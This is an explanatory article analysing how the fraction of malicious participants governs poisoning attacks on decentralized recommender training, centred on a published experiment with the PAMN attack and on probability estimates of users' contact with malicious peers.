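# How the Share of Malicious Participants Governs Poisoning in Decentralized Recommender Training

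## How recommenders are trained between peers, and what poisoning aims at

A recommender system uses records of what a person and others have chosen to predict which films, songs or shops that person will like, then shows the highest-scoring ones in a short list. Most companies collect these records on their own servers and train one model there. In a decentralized recommender, the records stay on users' devices. Each phone or laptop trains its own model on its user's records and improves it by swapping updates directly with other users' devices, without a server to combine them.

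This keeps private data on each user's device, but it also means that no central party inspects what the devices send each other. A malicious user, meaning a participant who sends poisoned updates, can feed harmful changes directly into other people's models. The attacker is whoever controls one or more malicious users, and an honest user is one who follows the training protocol. The lack of a server can both help and hinder the attacker. Mi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems*, warn that malicious participants spread bad updates more easily when peers exchange them directly. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built an attack for decentralized recommenders in *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures*, note that each malicious user reaches only a small circle of neighbours, whereas a server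 would pass the same poison to everybody. Which effect matters more depends on how many malicious users there are and on how much of what a given person receives comes from them.

### Embeddings and the training round

Most of what the devices exchange concerns embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item, and the model predicts how much a user will like an item by comparing their embeddings. In a small example, three users (Ana, Ben and Chloe) and four films each have an embedding of two numbers. The first number might track comedy and the second suspense, but nobody labels them, and training finds whatever numbers fit the records. The model calculates a score by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Ana's score for film A is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92.

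| Film | Embedding | Ana (1.0, 0.2) | Ben (0.2, 1.0) | Chloe (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| B | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| C | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| D | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Research systems are bigger but broadly similar. Zheng and colleagues use 32 numbers per embedding and pass each user-item pair through a small neural network instead of just multiplying and adding.

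Each device holds its owner's embedding and a full copy of the item table. *PipAttack* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains that designers commonly keep the owner's embedding on the device because it reveals the owner's tastes. Devices do share changes to the item table and the network's weights, and an attacker can use these shared changes to poison training. Ana's neighbours can therefore alter the numbers that represent film D, but not those that represent Ana.

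A training round goes roughly like this. Ana's device checks its predictions against her own history and computes a gradient, which gives, for every number in the item table, how fast the prediction error would rise if that number went up. It sends the gradient to Ana's neighbours and collects theirs. It combines the ones it has collected, moves the item table in the opposite direction, and starts the next round from the changed table. Zheng and colleagues write the combining step as

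$$V_i \leftarrow V_i - \gamma \cdot \mathrm{Agg}(\nabla V_k), \quad k \in N(i)$$

Here $V_i$ is user *i*'s copy of the item table, $N(i)$ is the set of their neighbours, and $\nabla V_k$ is the gradient that neighbour *k* computed from their own data. Agg is the rule that combines many gradients into one, in the simplest case by averaging them. The learning rate $\gamma$ sets the size of the step.

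Suppose Ana's neighbours are Ben and Chloe, who send her the gradients (−0.4, −1.0) and (0.2, −0.6) for film C. The average is (−0.1, −0.8). With a learning rate of 0.1, Ana's copy of film C moves from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.21, 0.98). The formula doesn't check where Ben's gradient came from, so he could have made it up. Ana computes her next gradient from the table Ben has just altered, so a little of his influence can pass to people he never contacts.

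### Who exchanges with whom

A federated recommender uses much the same mathematics, but with a central server. Each round, the server picks a random batch of users, sends them the current model, averages the gradients they return and applies the result to one shared item table. Zhang and colleagues sample 10% of users per round on a film dataset and 5% on an Amazon dataset. They also call this arrangement decentralized because the data stays on the devices, but the server still combines the updates, so one poisoned update that gets into its average reaches every user.

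The system that Zheng and colleagues attack still has a server, but only to match users with neighbours. The server periodically collects users' item tables, compresses them, measures their similarity and assigns each user the most similar others as neighbours (50 in the experiments). The devices then exchange gradients directly, because people with similar tastes are expected to have useful gradients to share. This idea goes back to the framework the experiments build on, *Privacy Preserving Point-of-interest Recommendation Using Decentralized Matrix Factorization* (2020), which starts from the observation that users in practice collaborate with people they have an affinity with. To become someone's neighbour, a malicious user therefore has to appear similar to them.

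Gossip learning needs no server, even for finding peers. A service called a peer sampler chooses a few peers for each node and gives it their addresses. The node sends its whole model to those peers, and each recipient merges the model into its own, usually by a weighted average. Nodes do not wait for one another. According to *TEE-based decentralized recommender systems* (2022), most decentralized approaches rely on some gossip protocol. Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, simulate 100 nodes, each of which sends its model to 7 uniformly random peers after every search its user makes. Their nodes learn to rank search results rather than recommend items, but they exchange models in the same way. Belal, Bellet and colleagues (2022), in *PEPPER*, make the sampling only partly random. Each node keeps some peers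 whose models did well on its own data and fills the remaining places at random.

When every participant is honest, training between peers works reasonably well, but unevenly. On New York check-in data, Belal and colleagues found that plain averaging between peers put 37.0% of users' hidden test items in the top 20, against 32.4% for plain federated averaging. On film ratings, peer averaging did worse, with 74.9% against 79.7%. These were simulations with about a thousand users at most, which is fairly typical of the field. *Secure Federated Graph-Filtering for Recommender Systems* (2025) observes that most decentralized recommenders use simple models and small subsets of data.

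### Promotion, sabotage and how to measure them

Targeted poisoning tries to change one chosen result, usually to get a particular item into as many people's lists as possible, while leaving other results intact. Untargeted poisoning tries to make results worse for everyone. *Spattack* (2025) treats the targeted kind as stealthier and typically more harmful in practice, since it can bias what people see without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues point out that targeted attackers also benefit from protecting the recommender's quality, because only an accurate recommender keeps a large audience to promote things to. Gregoriadis and colleagues study the untargeted threat, in which attackers try to make collaboration pointless by leaving honest users who join the network with a useless model.

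Either attacker can fake interactions and let the ordinary training code compute the gradient (data poisoning), or write the gradient directly (model poisoning). Model poisoning gives much finer control.

Researchers measure promotion with the exposure ratio, ER@K. For one target item, this is the fraction of users whose top K recommendations contain it, counting only users who have not already interacted with it. With several targets, the ratio is averaged over them. Zheng and colleagues and *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (2022) both define it this way. *FedRecAttack* (2022) instead computes, for each user, the fraction of eligible targets that appear in the top K recommendations, then averages over users. The two versions agree when there is a single target that nobody has interacted with. The formula in Zheng and colleagues includes malicious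 users, whose own lists presumably contain the target. At a malicious share of 1%, this hardly matters because it can inflate the ratio by at most one percentage point.

The hit ratio, HR@K, is supposed to measure ordinary recommendation quality, and here the definitions really do diverge:

- Zhang and colleagues hide one liked item per user and count how often it turns up in the top K.
- Belal and colleagues hide 15% of each user's items, rank each hidden item against 100 random unrated ones, and report the fraction that land in the top K. Pure guessing would score about 20% at K = 20.
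- Zheng and colleagues report the fraction of the top 20 items that are relevant to the user, which most people would call precision.

So you can't compare 79% in one paper with 0.36 in another to decide which recommender is better. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) also uses "HitRatio" for the exposure of the target item, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning in the other papers.

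In the film example, Ana has watched A, Ben has watched C and Chloe has watched B. Each also has a favourite hidden for testing, which is B for Ana and Ben and C for Chloe. Based on the table, the recommender suggests two unwatched films to each person: B and C to Ana, B and A to Ben, and C and A to Chloe. Each person's hidden favourite is among their recommendations, so HR@2 is 1 by the hidden-item definitions. Film D is not recommended to anyone, so its ER@2 is 0.

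Suppose poisoned updates drag film D's embedding from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) on all three devices. Its scores become 0.60 for Ana, 0.60 for Ben and 0.70 for Chloe, which puts it second on every list. ER@2 rises from 0 to 1, its maximum. HR@2 stays at 1 because D displaced only the runner-up. (Measured as precision, HR@2 is one half both before and after.) A list of 20 leaves even more room for other items, since one promoted item takes only one of the places. Promotion can therefore occur without general quality loss, and Zheng and colleagues found that the two effects appeared at different malicious shares.

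Pushing D harder, to (0.7, 0.7), puts it first on every list and moves the favourites to second. The hit ratio HR@2 still stays perfect, but nDCG@10 would fall because it depends on position. In the version Gregoriadis and colleagues use, the result at position *i* earns $(2^{rel}-1)/\log_2(i+1)$, where *rel* is its relevance grade. The score is the sum over the top ten divided by the sum for the ideal order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. With a single relevant item in second place, the score is $1/\log_2 3$, or 0.63, so the harder push lowers nDCG by over a third for each of the three users.

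### Three ways to count the attackers

The same attackers can make up very different fractions depending on the denominator. Suppose 10 of 1,000 participants are malicious. The population share, the malicious fraction of all participants, is then 1%. If Ana has 50 neighbours and 2 are malicious, her neighbourhood share, the malicious fraction of the peers whose updates she receives, is 4%. The item share is the poisoned fraction of all non-zero updates to one item's embedding. A device normally computes a non-zero gradient only for items in its training batch, which are items its owner has interacted with plus a sample of others for contrast, so few neighbours send non-zero updates for an obscure film such as film D. If only 3 of Ana's 50 neighbours do, and 2 of those 3 updates are poisoned, the item share for film D is 67%.

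Published experiments nearly always vary the population share, which Zheng and colleagues call ξ, Zhang and colleagues call ζ, and Gregoriadis and colleagues call β. It is the easiest of the three shares to set in a simulation, but it affects Ana's device only indirectly, because the device averages what her neighbours send. Some attackers take over existing accounts, while others inject new ones, which increases the total number of accounts. Adding 100 fake users to 1,000 real ones therefore gives a population share of 9.1%, not 10%.

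### Worse than what?

The degradation point is the share of malicious participants at which honest users' recommendation quality falls below a stated baseline. At least three baselines are reasonable, and they can give quite different degradation points.

One baseline for judging whether poisoning has degraded a recommender is the same system without an attack, which Zheng and colleagues use. It is strict, since any measurable loss counts. The second is the local-only baseline, the quality a user gets by training on their own data and exchanging nothing. This is the baseline that should matter to a self-interested user, because below it they would do better to disconnect. Gregoriadis and colleagues report both. On one web-search dataset with idealized clicks, honest nodes reach an nDCG@10 of about 0.42 without an attack and 0.326 alone. With 20% of nodes malicious and no defence, one simple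 attack lowers their score to 0.089, below both baselines. Under the same attack, a defence that discards outlying updates keeps it at 0.347, so the system has degraded by the first baseline but not by the second.

The gap between the two baselines also varies widely. Gregoriadis and colleagues include a reference system whose nodes know which peers are malicious and ignore them. On one dataset it scores only 0.03 higher than training alone (0.464 against 0.434), so an attacker needs to do very little damage before collaboration stops helping. On another, with noisier clicks, it scores 0.24 higher. Training alone does well in these simulations partly because every user has 300 searches to learn from and interests that never change. Recommender users often have much less data, which is the usual reason for collaborating. Their local-only baseline is therefore probably lower, and an attacker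 would need a larger share of malicious peers to push them below it.

The third baseline is a non-personalized popularity list, which gives everyone the same most-chosen items, minus whatever each person has already had. Zhang and colleagues note that music services display hot tracks and shopping sites show sales counts, so a user could often get such a list without exchanging any updates. A personalized system that does worse than this is hard to justify. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Gregoriadis and colleagues report this baseline. It would be especially useful for the Amazon music data in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, where the unattacked system has an HR@20 of 0.0126, or about one relevant item in every four lists of twenty.

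## The experiment that varied the malicious share from 0.2% to 5%

Zheng and colleagues posted their study in April 2024 and describe it as the first attempt to look for this weakness in decentralized recommenders. It seems to be the only published experiment that measures both promotion and general quality in such a system as the malicious share rises. The details of the set-up matter because any estimate of a critical share has to rely on the experiment's five data points.

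### The data and the neighbours

The experiments use two public datasets of ratings. MovieLens-1M has 1,000,208 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, or about 166 per person. Amazon Digital Music has 169,781 ratings of 11,797 products by 16,566 people, or about 10 per person. Zheng and colleagues drop people and items with fewer than five ratings and treat every remaining rating, even one star, as a sign of interest. They train on 80% of the data and test on the other 20%.

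This split partly explains the low music scores. Someone with 10 ratings has about two held back, so even a perfect list of 20 could contain only two relevant items, for an HR@20 of 0.1. The unattacked system's 0.0126 is about an eighth of that ceiling. A typical MovieLens user has about 33 films held back, enough to fill the whole list. The unattacked score there is 0.3635, or roughly seven relevant films out of 20, so a loss of quality is much easier to see.

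Each user has 50 neighbours, whom the server reassigns at intervals during training. These neighbours make up only 0.8% of the MovieLens users and 0.3% of the Amazon users.

The attacker takes over existing accounts only after the first round of matching, so the malicious users start with neighbours that the server picked because they resembled the accounts' real owners. Newly registered fake accounts would first have to be matched with such neighbours, so the results describe a fairly favourable starting position for the attacker. Because no accounts are added, a population share of 1% is 60 of the original 6,040 accounts on MovieLens and about 166 on Amazon. The attacker sees only the gradients that honest neighbours send, not their histories or user embeddings.

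### What the attack is for

The attack is called PAMN, short for Poisoning with Adaptive Malicious Neighbors. It is a targeted attack that promotes unpopular items.

A malicious user has to keep resembling its neighbours, or the server may replace them at the next matching. Each malicious account therefore learns from its neighbours' gradients much as an honest device would, and its item table stays close to theirs. Accounts with different neighbours end up with different tables and send different poison, which is why the name includes "adaptive".

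With resemblance alone, the malicious accounts would develop similar profiles, compete for the same honest users, and never meet anyone with other tastes. PAMN therefore pushes the accounts' profiles apart. Each account then sends gradients that favour the target item over the items it would otherwise recommend. The attack relies on the accounts being similar enough to real users that an item that ranks highly across a varied set of malicious accounts will also rank highly on honest devices. It also promotes some "substitute" items that resemble the target, which strengthens the target's own position.

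Zheng and colleagues removed the variety and the substitute items, each in turn, on MovieLens, and the attack became weaker both times. They attribute the first result to the malicious accounts reaching fewer kinds of users without variety. That is plausible, but they don't report how many honest users the accounts reached in either version. More varied accounts might also produce poison that works better on the users already within reach.

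### Results with 1% of users malicious

The main comparison holds the population share at 1% and changes the attack.

| Attack | ER@20, MovieLens | ER@20, Amazon | HR@20, MovieLens | HR@20, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMN | 0.8627 | 0.9168 | 0.3622 | 0.0124 |
| PSMU | 0.1478 | 0.0271 | 0.3495 | 0.0118 |
| Explicit boosting | 0 | 0 | 0.3581 | 0.0120 |
| Random interactions | 0 | 0 | 0.3531 | 0.0113 |
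| None | 0 | 0 | 0.3635 | 0.0126 |

Under PAMN, 60 accounts raised the exposure ratio on MovieLens from zero to 86%. If there was a single target that hardly anyone had rated, about 5,200 people now had it in their top 20. On Amazon, the exposure ratio was 92%.

The other attacks did far worse with the same number of accounts. Adding random interactions that include the target produced no measurable exposure, and neither did explicit boosting, a method from Zhang and colleagues' *PipAttack* that raises the target's score directly. PSMU did better than both. Yuan (2023) developed it in *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems* for systems with a central server, where synthetic users can all follow one strategy because the server passes the result to everybody. Zheng and colleagues adapted PSMU to direct exchange between neighbours and attribute its limited reach to that uniform strategy.

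With the same share of malicious participants, PAMN's exposure was almost six times PSMU's on MovieLens and 34 times on Amazon. A statement such as "1% is enough" therefore means little unless the attack is specified. The comparison probably favors PAMN somewhat, since its designers built it for this setting and had to adapt the rival attacks, but the adaptation problems would have to be severe to explain a gap this large. The gap also suggests that a better attack could work with a smaller share than any minimum found for PAMN.

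Ordinary recommendation quality barely changed under PAMN. The MovieLens hit ratio fell by 0.0013, which is about one relevant film lost in every 38 lists. Zheng and colleagues conclude that none of the four attacks had a significant effect on quality. This seems to understate the damage from the random attack, which cut the Amazon system's hit ratio by a tenth (0.0126 to 0.0113), and from PSMU, which cut the MovieLens system's by nearly 4%. The table contains single values with no measure of variation between training runs, so it's hard to tell real damage from chance.

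PAMN's hit ratio fell by 0.0013, which is less than one might expect. A film that enters a list of 20 has to push another film out. If one target entered 86% of the lists and nothing else changed, a drop that small would mean that the displaced film was relevant only about 3% of the time. Films in the unattacked lists are relevant 36% of the time on average. The last film on a list should be relevant less often than average, but a twelvefold difference is surprising. Chance variation between runs could explain it, as could an evaluation that removes target items before calculating the hit ratio.

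The main finding doesn't depend on this. If the displaced films had been as good as the average one, the hit ratio would have dropped by about 0.016, or 4% of its original value. Most users would hardly notice that loss, while nearly every user would have the promoted film in their list. There is therefore good evidence that promotion can succeed at a 1% malicious share without wrecking the recommender, though the figure of 0.3622 is less reliable.

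The exposure figures have a smaller problem, which is that the published formula also counts malicious users. This has little effect for PAMN on MovieLens, where exposure among honest users would still be 0.861 even if all 60 malicious accounts had the target in their lists. It could matter for PSMU on Amazon, where the attacker's own accounts could contribute up to 0.01 of the reported 0.0271.

The exposure ratio of zero hints that the calculation left out malicious users, even though the formula includes them. Explicit boosting works on the attacker's own accounts first, so if those accounts had counted, success there alone would have produced a ratio of about 0.01. But the boosting might also have failed on those accounts. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, a study of recommenders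 built from language-model agents, by explicitly excluding attackers from the success rate.

### The sweep from 12 accounts to 302

Zheng and colleagues then ran PAMN on MovieLens at five malicious shares, from 0.2% to 5%. They plot exposure and quality for all five but describe only three in words. The exact values for 1% come from the comparison above. The table below adds the number of malicious accounts at each share and the number of neighbour places those accounts would fill if each served 50 people.

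| Population share | Malicious users | Neighbour places | Exposure of the target | Recommendation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12 | 600 | Low | Comparable to no attack |
| 0.5% | 30 | 1,500 | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| 1% | 60 | 3,000 | High (0.8627) | Stable (0.3622) |
| 2% | 121 | 6,050 | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| 5% | 302 | 15,100 | Not discussed | Notably lower |

As the malicious share rises, PAMN promotes its target before it reduces general recommendation quality. With 12 malicious accounts, it does little of either. With 60, it promotes the target to most users and leaves quality roughly unchanged. With 302, it also damages the recommender, which counts as a failure for a targeted attack.

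The 1% and 5% figures are shares the researchers tested, not thresholds. Their discussion suggests that exposure starts to rise sharply somewhere between 12 and 60 accounts, and that performance degrades relative to the unattacked system somewhere between 60 and 302. Each range spans a factor of five. "Notably lower" also doesn't specify the size of the loss, and a 5% drop would have very different consequences from a 50% drop.

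The sweep can't separate the effect of the malicious share from that of the number of attackers either. Because the network stays at 6,040 users with 50 neighbours each, doubling the share also doubles the number of malicious accounts and the average number of malicious neighbours. At the same 1% share, the Amazon experiment has 166 malicious accounts rather than 60, but exposure is only slightly higher. This is weak evidence that the share matters more than the number of accounts, because the two datasets also differ in sparsity and item popularity.

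### Do the explanations hold up?

Zheng and colleagues offer conjectures to explain each of the three results they discuss, but they report no separate experiments to test them. Simple arithmetic can still show which ones are plausible.

The paper's first suggested explanation for the low exposure at 0.2% is that each malicious user has a limited number of neighbours, so a few accounts can't spread the target widely. Twelve accounts with 50 neighbours each would reach at most 600 people, about a tenth of the network, which is consistent with the low exposure. At 1%, the same reasoning gives at most 3,000 people, half the network, but at least 5,150 honest users had the target in their lists (again assuming a single, rarely rated target). More than 2,000 of them would have had no malicious neighbour.

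The poison must therefore reach more than 50 people per account. Repeated matching may explain this, because it can introduce the malicious accounts to new honest users as training goes on. The matching rule may also explain it. The server gives each user the 50 most similar accounts, but the rule doesn't limit how many users' lists an account can appear on, so one account could appear on far more than 50. PAMN's varied, imitative profiles could make this more likely.

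Honest users seem a less likely route for the poison. The devices exchange gradients rather than whole models, and an honest device's gradient for a film its owner has never chosen is either zero or a push downwards. So the limit on neighbours is real, but less strict than the explanation implies. Logging which honest users ever had a malicious neighbour would show how much direct contact matters, and would be easy to do in a simulation.

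The second suggested explanation for the result at 0.2% is that honest users gradually learn the items' true embeddings, which undoes the attack. The mechanism is sound, since honest gradients do push down an inflated film when it is sampled as one the user hasn't chosen. However, the same correction operates at 1%, where exposure is 86%. Honest corrections would therefore have to outpace the poison from 12 accounts (0.2%) but not from 60 (1%). If they do, exposure at 0.2% should rise early in training and then fall.

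Measuring exposure throughout training would test this prediction. Hu and colleagues use a similar method with language-model agents, counting after every turn how many honest agents an attack has contaminated. They found that contamination generally grew quickly and then levelled off. They expected one of their attacks to be less effective than in its original setting because ordinary memory updates partly undo its effects. Their method would work for recommender training too, although their result doesn't carry over because their agents exchange text rather than gradients.

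The proposed explanation for the result at 1% is a "balance" between poisoned and honest gradients, but this only describes the result. The same description would fit any share at which exposure is high and quality is stable, and it gives no way to predict the share at which the balance will shift.

Zheng and colleagues give a more specific explanation for the 5% result. They suggest that too many gradients carry no actual knowledge, which hinders learning. But at this share the average user still receives gradients from 47 or 48 honest neighbours and only two or three malicious ones. If the malicious gradients were just empty, averaging would make each combined gradient about 5% smaller. The exchange would also lose the real data of 302 people, again about 5%. It's hard to see how either change would cause a notable fall in quality.

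Active harm seems a better explanation than missing knowledge, and the substitute items are one possible source of it. Each substitute that PAMN lifts into people's lists takes up a place, so three would fill 15% of a list of 20, in addition to the target's place. If a larger malicious share lifts more substitutes, quality would fall even though honest gradients still dominate the average. Counting the substitutes in honest users' lists and running a control in which the 302 accounts send nothing could tell these explanations apart.

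Part of the drop could also come from how the researchers measure it. They don't specify whether the hit ratio averages over malicious accounts, whose lists may be nearly worthless because the accounts train on randomly chosen items. If these accounts are included and score zero, then at 5% the hit ratio would fall from 0.3635 to 0.3453 even if no honest user were worse off. At 1% the same effect would be at most 0.0036. This effect would explain little of a large drop at 5%, but it could explain most or all of a drop of one or two percentage points.

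### How far the result extends

The sweep covers one attack on one dataset, with one type of model and one neighbourhood size. It doesn't test shares above 5%, where quality might collapse or level off. It also doesn't compare quality at 5% with the local-only baseline, so it can't show whether honest users would have done better to stop exchanging updates. Users in the sweep average whatever they receive. Zheng and colleagues also propose a defence that limits the size of gradients, but they test it at the default share of 1%.

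As of October 2026, no one seems to have replicated the experiment in a decentralized recommender. Mi and colleagues list PAMN among known attacks but do not repeat the measurement. The closest later work studies different systems or different goals.

*Towards Detection-Recovery Strategy for Robust Decentralized Matrix Factorization* (2024) reports that, in recommenders and similar systems where workers pass model parameters among themselves, even a minimal number of malicious workers can quickly spread significant damage through the model. This is compatible with the weak result at 0.2% in the MovieLens experiment, because a poisoned gradient there is averaged with dozens of honest ones, while a tampered parameter spreads its damage as it passes from worker to worker. The paper also describes harm to the model as a whole rather than the promotion of an item. Still, the contrast is a good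 reason not to treat 0.2% as a safe share for decentralized recommenders in general.

Gregoriadis and colleagues test a much wider range of malicious shares, from 0% to 50%, but their attacks on search ranking are untargeted, so there is no exposure ratio to compare. One malicious node is 1% of their 100-node network, so a simulation of that size can't reproduce the lower end of the MovieLens sweep, where PAMN goes from ineffective to reaching most of the network.

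## How a share of the network becomes attackers among one user's peers

With 1% of accounts malicious, PAMN put its target in the recommendation lists of 86% of MovieLens users. A malicious account can send poison directly only to users who have it as a peer, so it helps to know how many users do.

The simplest estimate supposes that every user's peers are random draws. If a fraction β of a large network is malicious, each peer is honest with probability 1 − β, and all *k* peers are honest with probability (1 − β)^*k*. The chance of having at least one malicious peer is therefore

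$$P(\text{contact}) = 1-(1-\beta)^k$$

The table applies this to 50 peers, the number in the MovieLens experiment. The last two columns show the chance that a user has met a malicious peer after several independent draws of 50.

| Population share | Average malicious peers out of 50 | One draw | Four draws | Ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 33.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 22.2% | 63.3% | 91.8% |
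| 1% | 0.5 | 39.5% | 86.6% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 1 | 63.6% | 98.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92.3% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula ignores that a user can't draw the same peer twice, but this barely changes the result here. The exact figure for 60 malicious accounts among 6,040 is 39.4%.

The fraction of users with at least one malicious peer grows almost in proportion to the malicious share of the network at first, then more slowly as new malicious accounts increasingly connect to users who already have one. Raising the malicious share from 0.2% to 1% multiplies this fraction by about four, while raising it from 1% to 5% only slightly more than doubles it. Most of the affected users also have few malicious peers. At a 1% malicious share, they have 1.27 on average, or about 2.5% of their neighbourhood.

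### From 39.5% contact to 86% exposure

The server in the MovieLens experiment matches users by similarity instead of at random, which can raise or lower the share of users who have a malicious neighbour. The 60 malicious accounts occupy roughly 3,000 neighbour places. If they all resembled each other closely enough to appear on the same lists, they could fill every place for just 60 users, or 1% of the network. If no two shared a list, they would reach half the network. Random matching would reach 39.5%, near the top of that range.

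A single matching could reach 86% of users only if the malicious accounts appeared on unusually many neighbour lists. With random overlaps, each account would have to appear on nearly 200 lists, about four times the average. The matching rule allows this, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many lists included each account.

A simpler explanation is that the server reassigned users' neighbours. At a 1% share, four independent draws of neighbours would bring 86.6% of users into contact with a malicious account, very close to the measured exposure. The match may well be a coincidence, since Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the server reassigned neighbours. The explanation also assumes that a single contact is enough to get the target into a user's list. If it is right, exposure at a 0.2% share should have been about 33%. Zheng and colleagues call the exposure at that share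 "low", which could describe 33% but would fit a much smaller number better.

Honest users are unlikely to spread the poison in the MovieLens experiment, but they are a major route for it in gossip learning, where they forward whole models. *GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025), a study of gossip learning under attack, describes poisoned models spreading "hop after hop" from a malicious node's immediate neighbours to the rest of the network.

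Suppose each node in a large gossip network merges the models of 7 random peers every round, and 1% of nodes are malicious. Only 6.8% of nodes have a malicious peer in a given round. The figure rises to about 43% if we also count their peers' peers from the previous round, and to 98% if we go back one more round. The poison weakens with each merge, though. If each node averages its own model equally with the 7 it receives, poison from three steps away arrives with 1/512 of its original weight.

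The remaining candidate is PAMN's imitation of many different tastes. It clearly contributes something, since exposure fell without it. The part of PAMN that creates this variety acts on the accounts' user embeddings, which the server never receives, so variety can affect matching only by changing the item tables. It changes them through the same gradients that carry the poison, so removing it doesn't show whether variety raises exposure by bringing attackers into contact with more users or by strengthening the poison.

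The evidence distinguishes contact with a malicious account from influence by it. With the same number of accounts and the same matching rule, PSMU reached only 15% of lists and explicit boosting reached none. Unless the accounts in those attacks were extraordinarily isolated, many users had a malicious neighbour but never saw the target. PAMN's result is also hard to explain by direct contact through one random, permanent set of neighbours. The evidence doesn't show how much repeated matching, popular malicious accounts and variety each contributed.

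A control run that freezes everyone's neighbours after the first matching would show how much refreshing adds. A second that sets honest users' gradients for the target to zero would cut off any indirect route, but it would also remove the corrections that push the target back down.

### Fixed peers against refreshed peers

Refreshing a user's peers matters most when malicious users are rare. If 0.2% of users are malicious, a user who draws 50 peers once has a 9.5% chance of meeting at least one malicious user. After ten independent draws, the user has met 500 peers, and the chance rises to about 63%.

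Real refreshes usually bring in fewer new peers than this. In many peer-to-peer systems, nodes find new peers by swapping parts of their current peer lists. *PeerSwap* (2024), a study of how random such samples are, notes that a node's peers stay strongly correlated with its initial ones for the first few exchanges. If each refresh replaced only 10 of a user's 50 peers, ten successive sets would contain 140 different people, and the chance of contact with at least one attacker at a 0.2% malicious share would be 24% rather than 63%. Matching by taste probably repeats even more peers, since people's tastes don't change much during training.

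Refreshing peers spreads exposure to attackers across more users without changing how much poison the average user receives. With a 0.2% malicious share and fixed random peers, 9.5% of users have a malicious peer in every round and the rest never do, whereas with a fresh draw each round, every user has a malicious peer in about 9.5% of rounds. Refreshing helps the attacker if the damage from a brief contact lasts, but hurts the attacker if honest updates undo it before the next contact. Belal and colleagues designed their defence on the premise that learning can recover from untargeted poisoning given enough time. The MovieLens experiment doesn't settle whether the effect of promoting an item fades as readily between contacts.

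Refreshing peers can improve accuracy even without attackers. *Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) trained image classifiers on 96 nodes and compared fixed peers with peers redrawn every round. After 3,000 rounds, accuracy was 65.3% with redrawn peers, 63.4% with fixed random peers, and 61.8% with an unlucky fixed arrangement in which only two links connected the two halves of the network.

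The advantage seems to hold under attack as well. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) compares its method, in which each node draws new peers every round, with defences for fixed networks that have the same number of connections. Drawing new peers made training more robust, especially when each node had few peers, and the worst-off honest node consistently did better. This is probably because in a fixed network some node is likely to be stuck with a bad set of peers for the whole of training. The comparison used image classifiers and untargeted attacks, so it provides little evidence about promotion.

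### From one malicious peer to a majority

A user with one malicious peer among 50 still receives 49 honest updates. Many defences against untargeted poisoning follow the majority, so they can cope with a few malicious peers but not with a malicious majority. In the MovieLens experiment, with random matching and a 1% malicious share, the probability that more than half of a user's 50 peers were malicious would be around 10⁻³⁸, so PAMN's success can't have depended on malicious majorities.

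It is a much more realistic danger when users have few peers. Consider a network of 100 nodes, 20 of them malicious, in which an honest user draws 7 peers from the 99 others. (These are the sizes in Gregoriadis and colleagues' search-ranking simulation, although nodes there send models to their peers rather than requesting them.) The number of malicious peers, *X*, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

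$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{20}{x}\binom{79}{7-x}}{\binom{99}{7}}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to choose *x* of the 20 malicious nodes and the other 7 − *x* peers from the 79 honest ones. The denominator is the number of ways to choose any 7 peers from the 99 nodes. Adding the probabilities for 4, 5, 6 and 7 malicious peers gives a 2.9% chance of a malicious majority, even though the average draw contains 1.4 malicious peers.

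Users draw peers many times, so a 2.9% risk per draw adds up. Over 100 independent draws, the chance of at least one malicious majority is 1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Malicious nodes out of 100 | At least one malicious peer in 7 | Malicious majority in one draw | Malicious majority at least once in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 54% | 0.17% | 15% |
| 20 | 81% | 2.9% | 95% |
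| 30 | 93% | 12% | Over 99.9% |

The chance that most of a user's peers are malicious depends far more strongly on the malicious share of the network than the chance that at least one is. Halving the malicious nodes from 20 to 10 cuts the chance of at least one malicious peer by a third, but makes a malicious majority about 17 times less likely.

### The effective adversarial fraction

A defence must work for unlucky draws as well as average ones. Robust aggregation, which combines updates by a rule that limits the effect of extreme or harmful ones, usually works only if the number of malicious updates arriving at once stays within a limit. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* for a central server that samples some of its users each round. In their simplest example, the server samples one user per round, and training is safe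 only if every sampled user is honest. If a share β of users is malicious, this has probability (1 − β)^*T* over *T* rounds. With 1% of users malicious, the probability over 100 rounds is only 37%.

Without a server, every honest user makes a separate draw in every round, so there are many more chances for a bad one. El Mrini and colleagues adapt the analysis to this setting and define the effective adversarial fraction as

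$$\frac{\hat b}{s+1}$$

Here *s* is the number of peers each user draws, and the 1 accounts for the user's own model, which also goes into the combination. With high probability, no honest user draws more than $\hat b$ malicious peers in any round of training. If the fraction is below one half, honest models almost certainly outnumber malicious ones in every combination any honest user makes.

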